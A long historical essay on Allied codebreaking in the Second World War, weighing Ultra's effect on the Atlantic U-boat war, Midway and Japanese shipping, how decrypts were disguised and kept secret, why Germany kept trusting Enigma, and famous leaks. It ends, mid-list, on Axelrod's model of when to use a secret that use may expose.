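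The Soviet front sets a less clear limit on the estimate. Soviet troops were about 40 miles from Berlin by early February 1945, and they might have finished the war without a landing in France. But Germany could have sent many of its western divisions east if it had not expected an invasion. Hinsley himself asked whether the Soviets would have won, lost or fought to a stalemate, and what the Allies would have decided about the bomb. He said that not even counterfactual historians could answer these questions.

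He also tried to change as little of the real war as possible, so his estimate leaves out much of what the Allies would have done in response. For example, heavier shipping losses in 1941 and 1942 might have led them to move long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner. His estimate of one extra year of war looks defensible and two is possible, but four would require the atomic bomb and the Red Army to make almost no difference.

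### The Atlantic with and without Enigma

The U-boat war comes closest to a natural experiment, because the British gained access to naval Enigma, lost it for ten months and then regained it.

Hinsley's case for 1941 rests on tonnage. In the four months to the end of June, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December they averaged 120,000. He cited a calculation that rerouting had saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The simple difference between the two rates over six months is just under a million tons, and the rest comes from an allowance for the growing U-boat fleet. November's very low figure of 62,000 tons is weak evidence for rerouting, since the Germans had temporarily withdrawn their U-boats from the north Atlantic. (Hinsley gave Ultra some credit for this too. It had helped the British sink so many of Rommel's supply ships that Germany moved 21 U-boats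 to the Mediterranean.)

The economist Jens Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, measured the 1941 losses in ships instead of tons and saw no dramatic fall after the first break. He suggested that the Allies were still learning how to use the decrypts.

His account of convoy SC 48 shows how rerouting worked when it succeeded. On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley began reading messages sent two days earlier. At 10:40 it told the Admiralty about four U-boats near the convoy's path. The Admiralty alerted Washington half an hour later, and by 13:15 the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later the convoy ran into another U-boat by chance and lost three ships. Bletchley decrypted the instructions to that U-boat and its neighbours 26 hours too late.

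Oehlen found that losses rose to two or three times their earlier level during the blackout. Keegan's account, published by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, gives 129 sinkings in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, seven weeks before the blackout began, and German submarines had moved to the American coast, where ships sailed alone with almost no air cover and few escorts. Many of those ships would have been easy targets even if Bletchley had been reading every signal.

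The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group made a better comparison in *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a top-secret study from 1952. The comparison covers only the North Atlantic convoys, starts after the U-boats had begun to return to them, and allows for the number of U-boats and convoys at sea. The rates below are relative to the second half of 1942, which is set to 1.

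| | July–December 1942 | January–May 1943 | Mid-September 1943–March 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied reading of U-boat Enigma | None until the last days of December | Partial, often late | Complete and prompt |
| Convoys on which the Germans had useful decrypts | 37% | 72% | 5% |
| Rate at which a U-boat found convoys | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rate at which a U-boat sank ships | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.15 |

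When the Allies began reading Enigma again, each U-boat found convoys less often but sank slightly more ships. Keegan (2007) pointed out the same puzzle in *The Battle of the Atlantic*: the British were often reading Enigma in real time in early 1943, when the worst convoy battles of the war took place.

German codebreaking explains part of the puzzle. The Germans were reading Allied convoy signals, and a convoy was nearly twice as likely to meet a U-boat when they had useful information about it (49% against 26%). The effect of Allied codebreaking is clearer among the convoys on which the Germans had no such information. For those convoys, the area of ocean that a U-boat effectively searched in a day fell 43%, from 2,450 square miles in late 1942 to 1,400 in early 1943. The Group attributed the drop to Allied decrypts, though weather or air patrols may account for some of it.

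The number of U-boats also matters. The average in the convoy area doubled from 35 in December 1942 to 70 in March 1943, and Hinsley thought that by March there were too many to steer around. Between March 1943 and March 1944, the Group counted 20 cases in which the Allies had timely decrypts about a patrolling pack, and the pack still found a convoy in 16 of them. When the decrypts came late or not at all, packs found convoys in 15 of 17 cases. The Group warned against drawing conclusions from these figures, since a diversion that saved one convoy might leave a pack free to meet another.

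The U-boats' defeat in spring 1943 was sudden. In March they sank 48 ships in the North Atlantic convoy war and lost six submarines. In May they sank 19 ships and lost 34 submarines, and their command withdrew them. Between February and May the Allies sank 60 U-boats there, 30 with land-based aircraft, 27 with surface ships and three with carrier aircraft. Long-range aircraft had closed the mid-ocean gap where convoys had had no air cover. Escorts had better radar and could take bearings on a U-boat's radio from on board. Hinsley accepted that the Allied offensive would have been impossible without these changes and argued that Ultra multiplied their effect.

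The last column of the table suggests a rough division of the credit. If U-boats had become worse at finding convoys and nothing else had changed, sinkings would have fallen by about a third. They actually fell by 85%, so most of the drop came from what happened after a U-boat made contact, when escorts and aircraft mattered more than rerouting. The division is rough because air patrols also made convoys harder to find, and decrypts also helped the Allies reinforce escorts. The Group concluded that it could not say how much credit each factor deserved.

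Decrypts helped the Allies hunt U-boats. In the mid-Atlantic in the summer of 1943, a U-boat whose position the Allies had recently decrypted had a 2% chance of being sunk each day, against 0.6% for the others. The 2% figure rests on only five sinkings. Clay Blair, an American historian of the U-boat war, counted nine German refuelling submarines lost that summer and found that decrypts had helped to sink only two. He dismissed as a myth the popular story that Enigma had enabled the Allies to wipe them out. The Group's list is consistent with his count. It includes five refuellers that a prompt decrypt could have led the Allies to, but three of them were sunk later, between October 1943 and June 1944.

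### Counting the ships saved

Oehlen tried to avoid these confounders by comparing U-boats with one another on the same day. He extracted the details of 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to the end of the war and matched them to the records of 676 submarines. Whenever a decrypt revealed a U-boat's position, he compared that boat with others on patrol whose positions the Allies had not decrypted that day or in the previous five days. Better radar or bad weather should have affected both groups about equally.

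U-boats on patrol sank an average of 0.89 merchant ships per hundred days at sea. For at least five days after the Allies read a message revealing a boat's position, its sinking rate was lower by 0.72, or about 80%. The boat's own chance of survival hardly changed, as the Allies sank roughly one additional U-boat for every 90 such messages.

He multiplied 7,443 revealed positions by six days and by 0.0072 ships a day, which gives about 322 ships. A simulation added 99 more that the sunken U-boats would otherwise have attacked. The total is 421 ships saved, compared with 601 lost, so decrypts prevented about 40% of the losses that would have occurred without them.

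He also found a small natural experiment in German procedure. The Germans changed the plugboard of the naval Enigma every day but changed the rotors and rings only on odd dates, so Bletchley had less to work out on even dates. In 1944–45 it found the even-day keys about eight hours faster, against an average of 30 hours, and U-boats hit 23% fewer ships on those days. The check on this result is not clear-cut. When the Allies were not reading Enigma, the gap in ships hit between odd and even days was about as large in absolute terms, but it was only 6% of the much higher losses and could easily have been chance.

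The figure of 421 may be too high. A U-boat might have reported its position because it was short of fuel or heading home, in which case it would have sunk fewer ships even if nobody had read the message. Oehlen got similar results when he excluded messages that mentioned convoys, but this only addresses boats reporting a battle, not boats ending a patrol. He also counts six full days of effect for every report, which would count some days twice if a U-boat reported on consecutive days. However, he left out the loss of refuelling submarines, which shortened other boats' patrols, and that omission would make the figure too low.

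In a cruder check, Oehlen compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones in the four months before and after December 1942, and similarly estimated that the return of Enigma decrypts cut German sinkings by about 32%. A reduction of around a third therefore seems a reasonable estimate for the last two and a half years of the war. That is a large effect, but well short of the 85% fall in the sinking rate over the winter of 1943–44.

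### Midway

At Midway the link between decrypts and the result is much easier to trace. In spring 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet, wanted to destroy the American aircraft carriers that had escaped the attack on Pearl Harbor. He planned a feint towards Alaska, followed by an attack on Midway. When the American fleet came to defend the atoll, he would attack it with a second force waiting further west. NSA's *A Priceless Advantage* (1993) counts more than 200 ships in the two operations, including eight carriers and 11 battleships. Japan had ten carriers in May 1942, while the United States had three in the Pacific.

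American codebreakers could read some of the Japanese messages about the preparations. A unit on Corregidor, in the Philippines, had identified "AF" as Midway by 13 March, and the units in Hawaii and Melbourne came to agree. But as late as 20 May, some officers in Washington thought AF might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American West Coast.

The water ruse was meant to settle this argument. Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Hawaii unit, asked his colleagues how they could confirm that AF was Midway. Jasper Holmes, who knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, suggested having the island falsely report a water shortage. Hawaii could send the order by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not overhear. On 22 May Melbourne circulated a decrypted Japanese report that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

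Frederick Parker, an NSA historian, first wrote that there was no direct evidence of the ruse, because he could not find the order in the navy's files. Then Donald Showers, who had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes suggested the ruse, sent him an account. Parker published the account and the text of the decrypt in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, now knew the target, the approximate date and much of the Japanese force, but not where the carriers would be at any given hour. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, had to estimate that, and he was nearly right. The carriers arrived a day later than the Japanese plan required, and Layton had allowed for the weather that delayed them, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*.

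Nimitz still had to decide what to do. According to the Washington Examiner's *Victory at Sea*, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, hoped that the navy would stay within range of land-based aircraft and make "hit and run blows". Nimitz sent all three carriers to wait north-east of Midway. Yamamoto had scattered his fleet across the ocean, and only four of his carriers were close enough to fight on 4 June. Two others had stayed in Japan after the Battle of the Coral Sea in May, one damaged and the other short of aircrew. The American navy was weaker overall, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* (2017) gives the Americans 360 aircraft at the battle, including those based on Midway, against 248 Japanese.

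The American fleet nearly lost the Battle of Midway despite its codebreaking. Its torpedo bombers attacked first, scored no hits and lost most of their aircraft. Wade McClusky, who was leading the dive-bombers from the carrier *Enterprise*, reached the expected position and found empty sea. Though low on fuel, he kept searching, saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying north and followed its course to the carriers. Another group of dive-bombers arrived at almost the same moment. In HistoryNet's judgement, the Japanese were winning the Pacific war at ten that morning, and an hour later three of their carriers were on fire. Japan lost all four of its carriers in the battle and, by the U.S. Naval Institute's figures, more than 100 aviators, while the Americans lost one carrier, *Yorktown*.

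Elder's argument that the decrypts were decisive at Midway holds, because without them McClusky would not have had a carrier nearby to fly from. The outcome also depended on his decision not to turn back and on the luck that put the two groups over their targets together.

Codebreaking affected the Pacific war as a whole less than it first appears. Japanese planners hoped that a victory at Midway would put the US Pacific Fleet out of action for at least a year. The United States already had 11 carriers and 15 battleships under construction on the day of Pearl Harbor, which is why Yamamoto was in a hurry. An American defeat at Midway would probably have given Japan time, but it would not have stopped American shipbuilding.

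### Yamamoto and Japan's merchant ships

In April 1943 American codebreakers read a message with the timetable for Yamamoto's tour of bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. On 18 April American fighters shot down his aircraft, killing him. They could hardly have arranged the attack without the decrypt. His death deprived Japan of its best-known admiral and damaged morale, but the balance of ships and aircraft was already turning against Japan, and his absence did not clearly decide any later battle.

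The attack on Japanese shipping did more damage over a longer period. From 1943 the Americans regularly read the signals that gave Japanese convoys' routes and expected positions, and passed the information to their submarines. A submarine could then wait on the route instead of searching thousands of square miles. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, which left its factories short of oil and raw materials.

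It is hard to say how much of this the decrypts achieved. The Americans were also sending more submarines to sea, and in late 1943 they finally fixed torpedoes that had often failed to explode. It is plausible that codebreaking strangled Japan's economy, but no estimate comparable to Oehlen's seems to exist for the Pacific.

### When good intelligence did not help

Information can do little for a force too weak to use it. The British had the German plan for invading Crete in May 1941 and still lost the island. The defenders had almost no air cover and few heavy weapons, and once the Germans held an airfield they could fly in reinforcements. The British were much stronger after El Alamein in late 1942, but even with plenty of tanks and a continuous stream of Ultra, they failed to cut off Rommel's retreat.

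Before Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers could read Purple, Japan's diplomatic cipher, but could not yet read the naval code that might have revealed more about the attack. On 6 and 7 December 1941 they decrypted Tokyo's long note breaking off negotiations, which showed that war was close. The note did not mention Hawaii because Japan's naval planners had not told its diplomats where they would strike.

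In December 1944 a German offensive surprised the Americans in the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg. Hitler had kept the orders for it off the radio. Decrypts revealed trains carrying troops west and aircraft gathering behind the front, but Allied staffs assumed that the Germans were preparing to meet an Allied attack. Hinsley thought that more careful attention to Ultra might have prevented the surprise. He said the same of Arnhem, the failed airborne attack in the Netherlands that September. On 5 September Bletchley had circulated a decrypt showing that German armoured units were near Arnhem to rest and refit. HistoryNet uses this decrypt to show that intelligence helps only if it reaches people who understand its significance.

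Three years of successful codebreaking may have helped the Germans surprise the Allies in the Ardennes. Commanders who were used to reading the enemy's orders could easily take the absence of attack orders as a sign that no attack was coming. Reading only part of the enemy's traffic can therefore do some harm, although Hinsley blamed the handling of the evidence rather than a lack of it.

### What the historians disagree about

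Keegan, one of the sceptics, draws his best argument from early 1943, when the Allies read Enigma but still lost convoys. The Operations Evaluation Group's figures support his account of the facts. They do not show that Ultra was useless at the time, because German codebreaking and the doubling of the U-boat force were increasing losses while Ultra was reducing them.

Blair argued in *Hitler's U-Boat War* that the submarines never came close to cutting Britain's supply line. Oehlen's data fit this view. Over the whole war, a ship in convoy had about a 0.8% chance of being sunk on any one voyage. The risk was 0.62% when the Allies were reading Enigma and 0.95% when they were not. The relative difference is large, but even at the higher rate more than 99 ships in 100 arrived. Grimsley (2015), a military historian who thinks the loss of Enigma would have been catastrophic for the Allies, agrees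 that the U-boats could not have knocked Britain out of the war. British planners thought the country needed 9.8 to 11.5 million tons of imports a year, and the U-boats never sank close to that much.

W. J. R. Gardner, in *Decoding History*, treated Ultra as one contributor to the Atlantic victory alongside escorts, aircraft, shipbuilding and the management of shipping. The Group had already reached much the same conclusion from the data, when it found that it could not separate the contributions. Phillips O'Brien argued more broadly in *How the War Was Won* that the Allies won mainly by using air and sea power to destroy German and Japanese equipment before it reached a battlefield, and that individual battles mattered much less than people think. If he is right, intelligence that wins a battle changes the war less than it seems to. For comparison with Oehlen's 421 saved ships, American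 yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighter.

Ralph Bennett, a historian who had worked at Bletchley, pointed out that the Allies did not use everything they knew. He thought they had probably spared some Axis tankers in the Mediterranean to protect the source. The observed results therefore measure Ultra's actual effect but may understate its potential.

Hinsley's best argument is about timing, and most of the sceptics' points do not address it. Ships, troops and landing dates depended on one another, so losses at sea could postpone an invasion. Reducing sinkings by a third matters more for meeting a 1944 invasion deadline than for Britain's survival.

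The evidence supports calling codebreaking decisive in individual battles, above all Midway. It supports a weaker claim for campaigns. The strongest candidates are the defence of Egypt in the summer of 1942 and the Atlantic in the second half of 1941, when the British had few other ways to protect their convoys. The case for both rests largely on the judgement of Hinsley and the commanders he cited. In the Atlantic in 1943, codebreaking probably brought victory sooner and with fewer losses, but the Allies would probably have won without it. The evidence does not support calling codebreaking decisive for the outcome of the war. The most it comfortably supports is that codebreaking shortened the war by about a year.

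## How was the secret kept, and how were such secrets lost?

To keep Germany and Japan from changing their ciphers, the Allies told very few people about the decrypts and tried to make every action based on them appear to have another cause. The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) warn that a captured paper, a prisoner's remark or one careless attack could deprive the Allies of this intelligence on every front at once.

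### A short list of readers

Security was poor at first. Bletchley decrypted German air force messages regularly from the spring of 1940. In a lecture published by King's College London (1992), Hinsley said that commanders could make little use of them for a year, partly because the British had no secure procedures for passing them on. In the autumn of 1940, Churchill asked who in the ministries and armed services was seeing decrypts. He then demanded a large cut in this "vast congregation", according to the history website Ghost Bombers.

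The British delivered Ultra through special liaison units, small teams attached to each headquarters that received it. Each unit used its own ciphers to decrypt incoming messages, showed them to the few officers entitled to see them, and later took them back and destroyed them. Under a June 1943 agreement, all field commanders were to receive Ultra through special channels of this kind (British Chiefs of Staff and U.S. Army, 1943).

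The July 1944 rules for the Pacific and Asia were meant to restrict Ultra to very few people. Normally nobody below the headquarters of an army, which might command 100,000 men, could receive it. Within a headquarters, the basic list was the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Each of them signed a promise to follow the rules and lost access on leaving the post. The U.S. War Department also advised against moving such officers to jobs where the enemy might capture them, and it banned any mention of Ultra in war diaries.

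### Giving every attack another cause

Under the same rules, no commander could attack a ship or land target known from Ultra unless a reconnaissance flight or other suitable camouflage came first. "Momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Officers could tell pilots only what a reconnaissance flight might have discovered. Orders to lower units could never give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship that the Allies knew of only from Ultra.

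USCIB, the American board that oversaw communications intelligence after the war, described more disguises in its review *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*. Staff attributed information to prisoners, deserters or a less important cipher, or wrote "manufactured" reports from secret agents. The US Navy gave its ships in the Atlantic estimates of U-boat positions and attributed them to direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by comparing bearings from several stations. Messages to American submarines in the Pacific mixed the intelligence with slang to make it look less like a translated decrypt.

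Until late 1943 the British presented all their high-grade decrypts as agents' reports. Ratcliff explains in *Delusions of Intelligence* that the imaginary agent, Boniface, supposedly worked in German command offices. Churchill kept using the name in telegrams to generals who knew the truth.

The sinking of a convoy on its way to Rommel in November 1941 shows how the system worked.

1. *Decrypt.* Bletchley read messages that gave the convoy's route and timing.
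2. *Sighting.* On the afternoon of 8 November an aircraft from Malta found the ships and reported them by radio.
3. *Attack.* Two British cruisers and two destroyers left Malta that evening, met the convoy soon after midnight and sank all seven merchant ships.
4. *Check.* Churchill worried about a naval signal from Malta that gave details of the convoy. Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, told him that it came from the aircraft's sighting, "which quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information". Gilbert (2011), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, prints the reply.

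The cover story was good because the sighting really happened. The Italians could have seen the aircraft or heard its report, and the sailors who sank the ships could honestly tell an interrogator how they had found them. Two weeks later a decrypt showed that the ships *Maritza* and *Procida* were carrying aircraft fuel to Benghazi and that the Germans could spare no aircraft to protect them. Churchill pressed the naval commander to act, and both ships sank within 24 hours. The same day, he asked Auchinleck to burn his copies of "all special stuff" while at the front.

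### Was Coventry sacrificed?

About 300 German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, killing 507 civilians (Gilbert, 2012). According to a popular story, Churchill knew the target from Enigma decrypts and left the city undefended to protect the source.

The story goes back to *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book by Frederick Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra. He wrote that the name Coventry appeared in a decrypt at three o'clock that afternoon and that he telephoned it to Downing Street. The International Churchill Society points out that he wrote entirely from memory. Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson soon published their own versions.

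The decrypts of 12 November showed that a large raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming but gave no clue about the target, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The name Coventry came from a German prisoner, who told a room-mate on 11 November that there would be a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham between the 15th and the 20th, according to an official note reproduced in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water" October-November 1940*. The air staff still thought London was the most likely target. Churchill was leaving for the country on the 14th but turned back to London to be there for the expected raid.

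By that afternoon the British had also detected the bombers' radio guidance beams, which pointed to the Midlands. They tried to defend the city by jamming the beams, sending up fighters and bombing German airfields, but the jammers used the wrong settings and the fighters shot down almost nothing.

The surviving files of Churchill's daily decrypts begin only in March 1941, so nobody can list everything he read that week. But whatever he read, the British had no need to abandon Coventry to hide Enigma, because either the prisoner or the beams would have explained a stronger defence of the city.

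### What concealment cost

The documented harm from this secrecy is less dramatic. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told the Americans that when decrypts were disguised as agents' reports, some readers knew the real source and others guessed it. A third group, which the United States Communications Intelligence Board called "entirely unimaginative", threw the reports away because they thought the agents were untrustworthy scoundrels.

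The United States restricted Magic, its intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers, so tightly in 1941 that many officials who made policy on Japan never saw it. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor concluded that the government had treated the broken code as more important than the information it produced. The committee thought careful paraphrasing would have protected the source. Wider circulation might have made commanders in Hawaii more alert, although the decrypts did not name Hawaii as a target.

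Allies who did not know about Ultra had to take its results on trust. The French First Army fought under an American army group that received Ultra. The Americans estimated that the opposing German force was about a quarter as strong as the First Army, while the French believed it was four times as strong. Nobody could show the French the evidence, and they protested for about six months before they began to trust the estimates.

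The rule against acting on Ultra alone may have done serious damage on Crete in 1941. Bernard Freyberg was the commander there. His son later said that Freyberg had wanted to strengthen the defence of Maleme airfield, which the Germans later captured, but could not do so without a second source. Other historians think Freyberg misread the decrypts and expected the main attack from the sea.

After the battleship *Bismarck* sank in May 1941, decrypts helped the Royal Navy round up the tankers and supply ships that the Germans had sent into the Atlantic to support her. The Admiralty spared two, *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim*, so that the sweep would not look too complete, but British warships then came across both by chance.

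### Why Germany kept trusting Enigma

The loss of so many supply ships within a few weeks alarmed the German naval staff. It considered spies, direction-finding and captured keys as explanations, and relied on its experts' opinion that nobody could solve Enigma by cryptanalysis. That September a British submarine arrived at a remote anchorage in the Cape Verde Islands just as U-boats were meeting there. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, doubted that this was a coincidence. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) describes how the navy reviewed its ciphers again in October and found no problem.

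German army codebreakers already had better evidence than this. In 1939 they had found decrypts of German messages among captured Polish papers, along with records of remarkably high salaries for two mathematics students. Meyer reports in *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the NSA, that they recognised that enciphering the message key twice was a weakness and ended the practice. But they doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because the attack would have needed either a huge amount of work with punched cards or a special machine, like the bombs the Poles had in fact built.

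The evidence that Enigma had been broken became much stronger in 1943. By then the German navy's codebreakers were reading the Allies' reports on U-boat positions. On 27 April one report placed five U-boats near a refuelling area where, Dönitz noted, no boat had used its radio for several days. Direction-finding could not explain how the Allies knew this. Dönitz called it disquieting, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. A few days later, partly for other reasons, he replaced his head of signals with Ludwig Stummel, who repeated that thorough investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

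In August 1943 an agent in the US Navy Department, whom German military intelligence considered its best source in Washington, reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The German naval staff called the report "very improbable" in its war diary but ordered a careful check. The navy also found that Allied forces had appeared at every one of its meetings at sea during part of that month. Its security staff concluded that the enemy was not reading its messages continuously, but changed the cipher settings in case the enemy had captured some.

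The last major alarm came in March 1944, when the British sank the tanker *Brake* in the Indian Ocean, a month after sinking another supply ship, *Charlotte Schliemann*. A U-boat captain who saw the *Brake* go down radioed that the enemy had presumably compromised the refuelling arrangements systematically. Within two days the German navy sent out emergency cipher settings based on the names of individual crew members. Its inquiry apparently concluded that direction-finding and radio traffic analysis could have given the ships away, according to the U.S. Navy's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*.

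In each of these inquiries, investigators asked whether anything other than cryptanalysis could explain the loss. Usually something could, because the Allies had arranged a sighting and their radar and direction-finding were very good. The pattern was also ambiguous, since U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of their 48 main meetings between September 1943 and March 1944, and the other 27 were apparently undisturbed. When no other explanation fitted, the investigators blamed treason or captured keys. The navy did accept that the Allies had almost certainly read its ciphers for a short time in 1943, but assumed they had done so by obtaining the complete set of keys.

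The German codebreakers also expected to find traces of any Allied success in the signals they were reading. They found few, since the Allies sent Ultra by one-time pad or in machine ciphers that Germany never broke. In March 1944 an American admiral nearly exposed the secret by sending an estimate of U-boat positions, based on decrypts, in a cipher the Germans could read. Dönitz's staff asked the U-boat concerned, U-843, whether it had been sighted. Its captain knew of no sighting, but he had sent a radio message six days earlier, and the U.S. Navy thought the Germans could not rule out that direction-finding had located the boat.

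Ratcliff blames the organisation of German intelligence and its assumptions more than the machine. Meyer's account supports her argument well. The army officer who held the captured Polish papers was on bad terms with his counterpart at the armed forces' high command. He told his counterpart that the papers showed a break into Enigma, but never let him see them. A prisoner also revealed that the British and Americans had a large joint "park" of punched-card machines, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, and nobody followed it up. In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff also criticises the naval investigators for flawed methods and for refusing to take rather obvious signs seriously.

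The Germans could take useful precautions even when they misjudged how their secrets were leaking. From 1944 the navy gave individual U-boats their own ciphers, probably to limit the damage from a captured machine. Breaking one of these took as much work as breaking a month of ordinary traffic, and the Allies had solved only two by April 1945. If every U-boat had used its own cipher a year or two earlier, Bletchley might have lost much of the Atlantic traffic without the Germans learning that their ciphers had been broken.

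Japan received a more direct warning and dismissed it as well. In April 1941 the German embassy in Washington reported that the Americans were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. Berlin told the Japanese ambassador, who told Tokyo in a telegram enciphered in Purple, which the Americans read. When Tokyo asked its Washington embassy whether it had any suspicions, the embassy first replied that it took strict precautions. On 20 May it reported that the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, though it did not know which. The foreign ministry tightened the handling of its ciphers but decided that Purple itself was safe and used it until 1945.

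The leak may have begun with an attempt to use the secret. According to the USCIB reviewer's recollection, Britain and the United States agreed to warn the Soviet Union of the coming German invasion, using information from Japanese diplomatic decrypts. Some historians suspect that the Soviet ambassador in Washington guessed the source and that his guess reached the Germans.

### Four leaks

In May 1927 the British government wanted to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Police had raided the Soviet trade organisation in London and found little, so the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in the House of Commons, and the government published them. Ministers had used decrypts in public quarrels with Moscow in 1920 and 1923, and the codebreakers had recovered after the Soviets changed their ciphers. This time the Soviets adopted one-time pads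 for their diplomatic and intelligence traffic. Britain could no longer read the most important Soviet messages for nearly twenty years, until mistakes in producing the pads let codebreakers read some of the traffic.

Herbert Yardley ran the American codebreaking bureau that read Japan's instructions to its delegates at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The government closed the bureau in 1929, and in 1931 Yardley, short of money, revealed its work in *The American Black Chamber*. The book sold even better in Japan than in the United States and embarrassed the Japanese foreign ministry, which was moving from codebooks to the Red cipher machine. It is hard to measure how much access the United States lost because of the book, since Yardley's bureau had already closed and Japan had probably begun work on Red before the book appeared. The US Army was reading Red by about 1936.

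On 7 June 1942, three days after the main fighting at Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, and named many of the Japanese ships. Its reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen a secret dispatch from Nimitz while travelling home on a navy transport. The government brought the case before a grand jury, but the navy would not explain to the jurors why the story mattered, because that would have revealed the secret. The jurors brought no charges. A congressman then said publicly that the navy had broken the Japanese code.

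Japan introduced a new JN-25 codebook in mid-August, less than three months after the previous one, and some American officers blamed the *Tribune*. No known Japanese record supports this. The Japanese may have already planned the change, or feared that the Marines who landed on Guadalcanal on 7 August had captured codebooks. The Americans had to rebuild their knowledge of the code over the following months, and by April 1943 they could read enough to find Yamamoto. Japan kept using the same kind of system, which suggests that it had not learned what the system's weaknesses were.

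Germany lost its own best source in 1943, when Allied decrypts of Enigma messages exposed it. The German navy had been reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and Americans used for Atlantic convoys. By December 1942 it was reading 80% of the messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. In May 1943 American analysts decrypted an order to U-boats that gave the position of convoy HX 237 at a particular minute. The escort had reported its position for the same minute in Naval Cipher No. 3, and the two positions were within two nautical miles of each other.

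The Allies had been slow to reach this proof. The British had recorded compromises as early as 1942, and American analysts had voiced suspicions in February 1943, after an attack on convoy ON 166. But the U.S. Navy had not given its analysts the convoy signals, so they could not compare the German orders with what the Allies had sent. The U.S. Navy's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* points out that it is hard to prove an enemy is reading a cipher, even when you are reading his messages, because a careful enemy disguises his source. In late May, when its losses were at their worst, the U-boat command stopped being careful and passed on more and more convoy intelligence.

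The Allies brought in a new cipher on 10 June. The U.S. Navy's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* counts at least 39 confirmed or presumed compromises in the first half of 1943 and only two confirmed ones after the change, in October and November. The Germans were effectively unable to read the convoy cipher for the last two years of the war. Italy changed sides in September 1943, three months after the new cipher came in, yet in July 1944 Stummel's staff told a Japanese officer that Italy's betrayal had caused the difficulties.

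A government that learns its codes have been broken can still choose the wrong remedy. The Soviets in 1927 and the Allies in 1943 saw their own words or positions repeated back to them, so they knew which system had failed, and they had a better replacement within reach. Japan's leaders learned from a book in 1931 that the Americans had read their messages, but they moved to a machine that the Americans also broke.

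### The silence until 1974

The United States revealed its success against Purple in 1945, during the Pearl Harbor investigation. Britain kept silent about Enigma, and thousands of people who had worked at Bletchley told nobody, often not even their families. A Polish book published in 1967 described Poland's break of Enigma, but former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking.

In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still wrote that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. He argued that they would never have kept quiet about it, and that former enemy specialists had assured him the naval machine was secure. Bertrand, the French officer who had supplied the key tables, published his account in 1973, and the British government allowed Winterbotham's book to appear the following year. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust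 in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime codemakers accepted that the Allies had broken their cipher only after Winterbotham's book appeared.

British officials kept silent in 1945 mainly because they wanted to go on reading other countries' ciphers and feared that Germans would claim to have lost the war unfairly, as many had after 1918. The first reason was sound, since many governments used rotor machines for years after the war. There is little published evidence for the common story that Britain gave captured Enigmas to newly independent countries in order to read their messages. The silence cannot have kept much from the Soviet Union, because John Cairncross, its agent at Bletchley, had passed it decrypts during the war.

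## When should a secret be used if use may destroy it?

Using a secret like Ultra may expose it, so its owner must decide which occasions justify the risk. The Allied rules on Ultra dealt with this problem, which also arises with double agents, surprise weapons and software flaws. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) put cracked codes in the same class as spies and new weapons, and asked when a government should risk such a resource and when to save it for a more important event.

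Axelrod proposed that the owner of a secret work out how high the stakes must be to justify using it, and wait until they reach that level. He illustrated this with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who holds out for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

Under this rule, an enemy who is saving a secret behaves on minor occasions exactly like an enemy who has none, so even a hundred quiet occasions are no evidence about what will happen on the important one. A navy whose routine sailings go undisturbed, for example, has learned little about whether its cipher will protect it on the day of an invasion. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents "just when the stakes get large".

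This applies only if the enemy is holding back. The British repeatedly rerouted Atlantic convoys using Enigma decrypts, and German investigators had many small incidents to examine.

### A formula for the threshold

Axelrod returned to the problem 35 years later with a colleague, Rumen Iliev. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) considers an attacker who knows of a flaw in a target's computers and must decide each year whether to exploit it. The attacker knows what is at stake this year, but only how likely different stakes are in future years. The decision depends on five quantities.

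- *Stealth, S*, is the chance that the secret still works next year if its owner uses it now.
- *Persistence, P*, is the chance that it still works next year if its owner leaves it alone.
- *The discount factor, w*, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.
- *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the owner's threshold in a given year.
- *G* is the average stake in the years when they do.

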